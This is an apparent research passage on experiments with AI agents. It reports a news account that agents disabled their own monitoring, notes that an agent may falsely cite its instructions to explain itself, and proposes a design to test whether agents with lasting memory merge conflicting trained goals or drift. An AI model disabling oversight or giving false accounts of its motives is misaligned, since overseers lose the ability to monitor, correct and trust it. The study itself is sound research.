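An agent's own explanation can't show whether it was trying to avoid oversight or to finish its task, because in either case it could cite its instructions, sincerely or falsely. Researchers need cases in which these two goals require different actions. Many of these should be cases in which the agent does nothing wrong, since incident reports leave those out. OpenAI is developing tests for a tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

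### How to test for merging

None of these experiments gave an agent conflicting goals of its own and enough time, memory and freedom to reconcile them. In most of the experiments, the goals came from prompts, and no run lasted much longer than a hundred steps. Researchers have also not tested what happens when an agent's weights keep changing as it learns from its own notes.

A better experiment would first train a model to have two habits, each in a different context, that undo each other's work. Many copies would then work on separate long projects, some with a lasting memory and some without. Nobody would tell them to look for inconsistencies. Afterwards, researchers would test every copy in contexts that neither habit had covered.

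If the copies with memory had merged their goals, each should make the same trade-off in every new context, even after the researchers deleted its notes about its goals but left its other memories. If their choices still followed the cues from training, their goals would have stayed context-dependent. If the copies had become different from one another without becoming more consistent, their goals would have drifted. The researchers would need to compare copies because, if they saw only one agent settle on a goal, they could not tell whether reflection tends to lead to that goal or whether that agent's history happened to lead it there.
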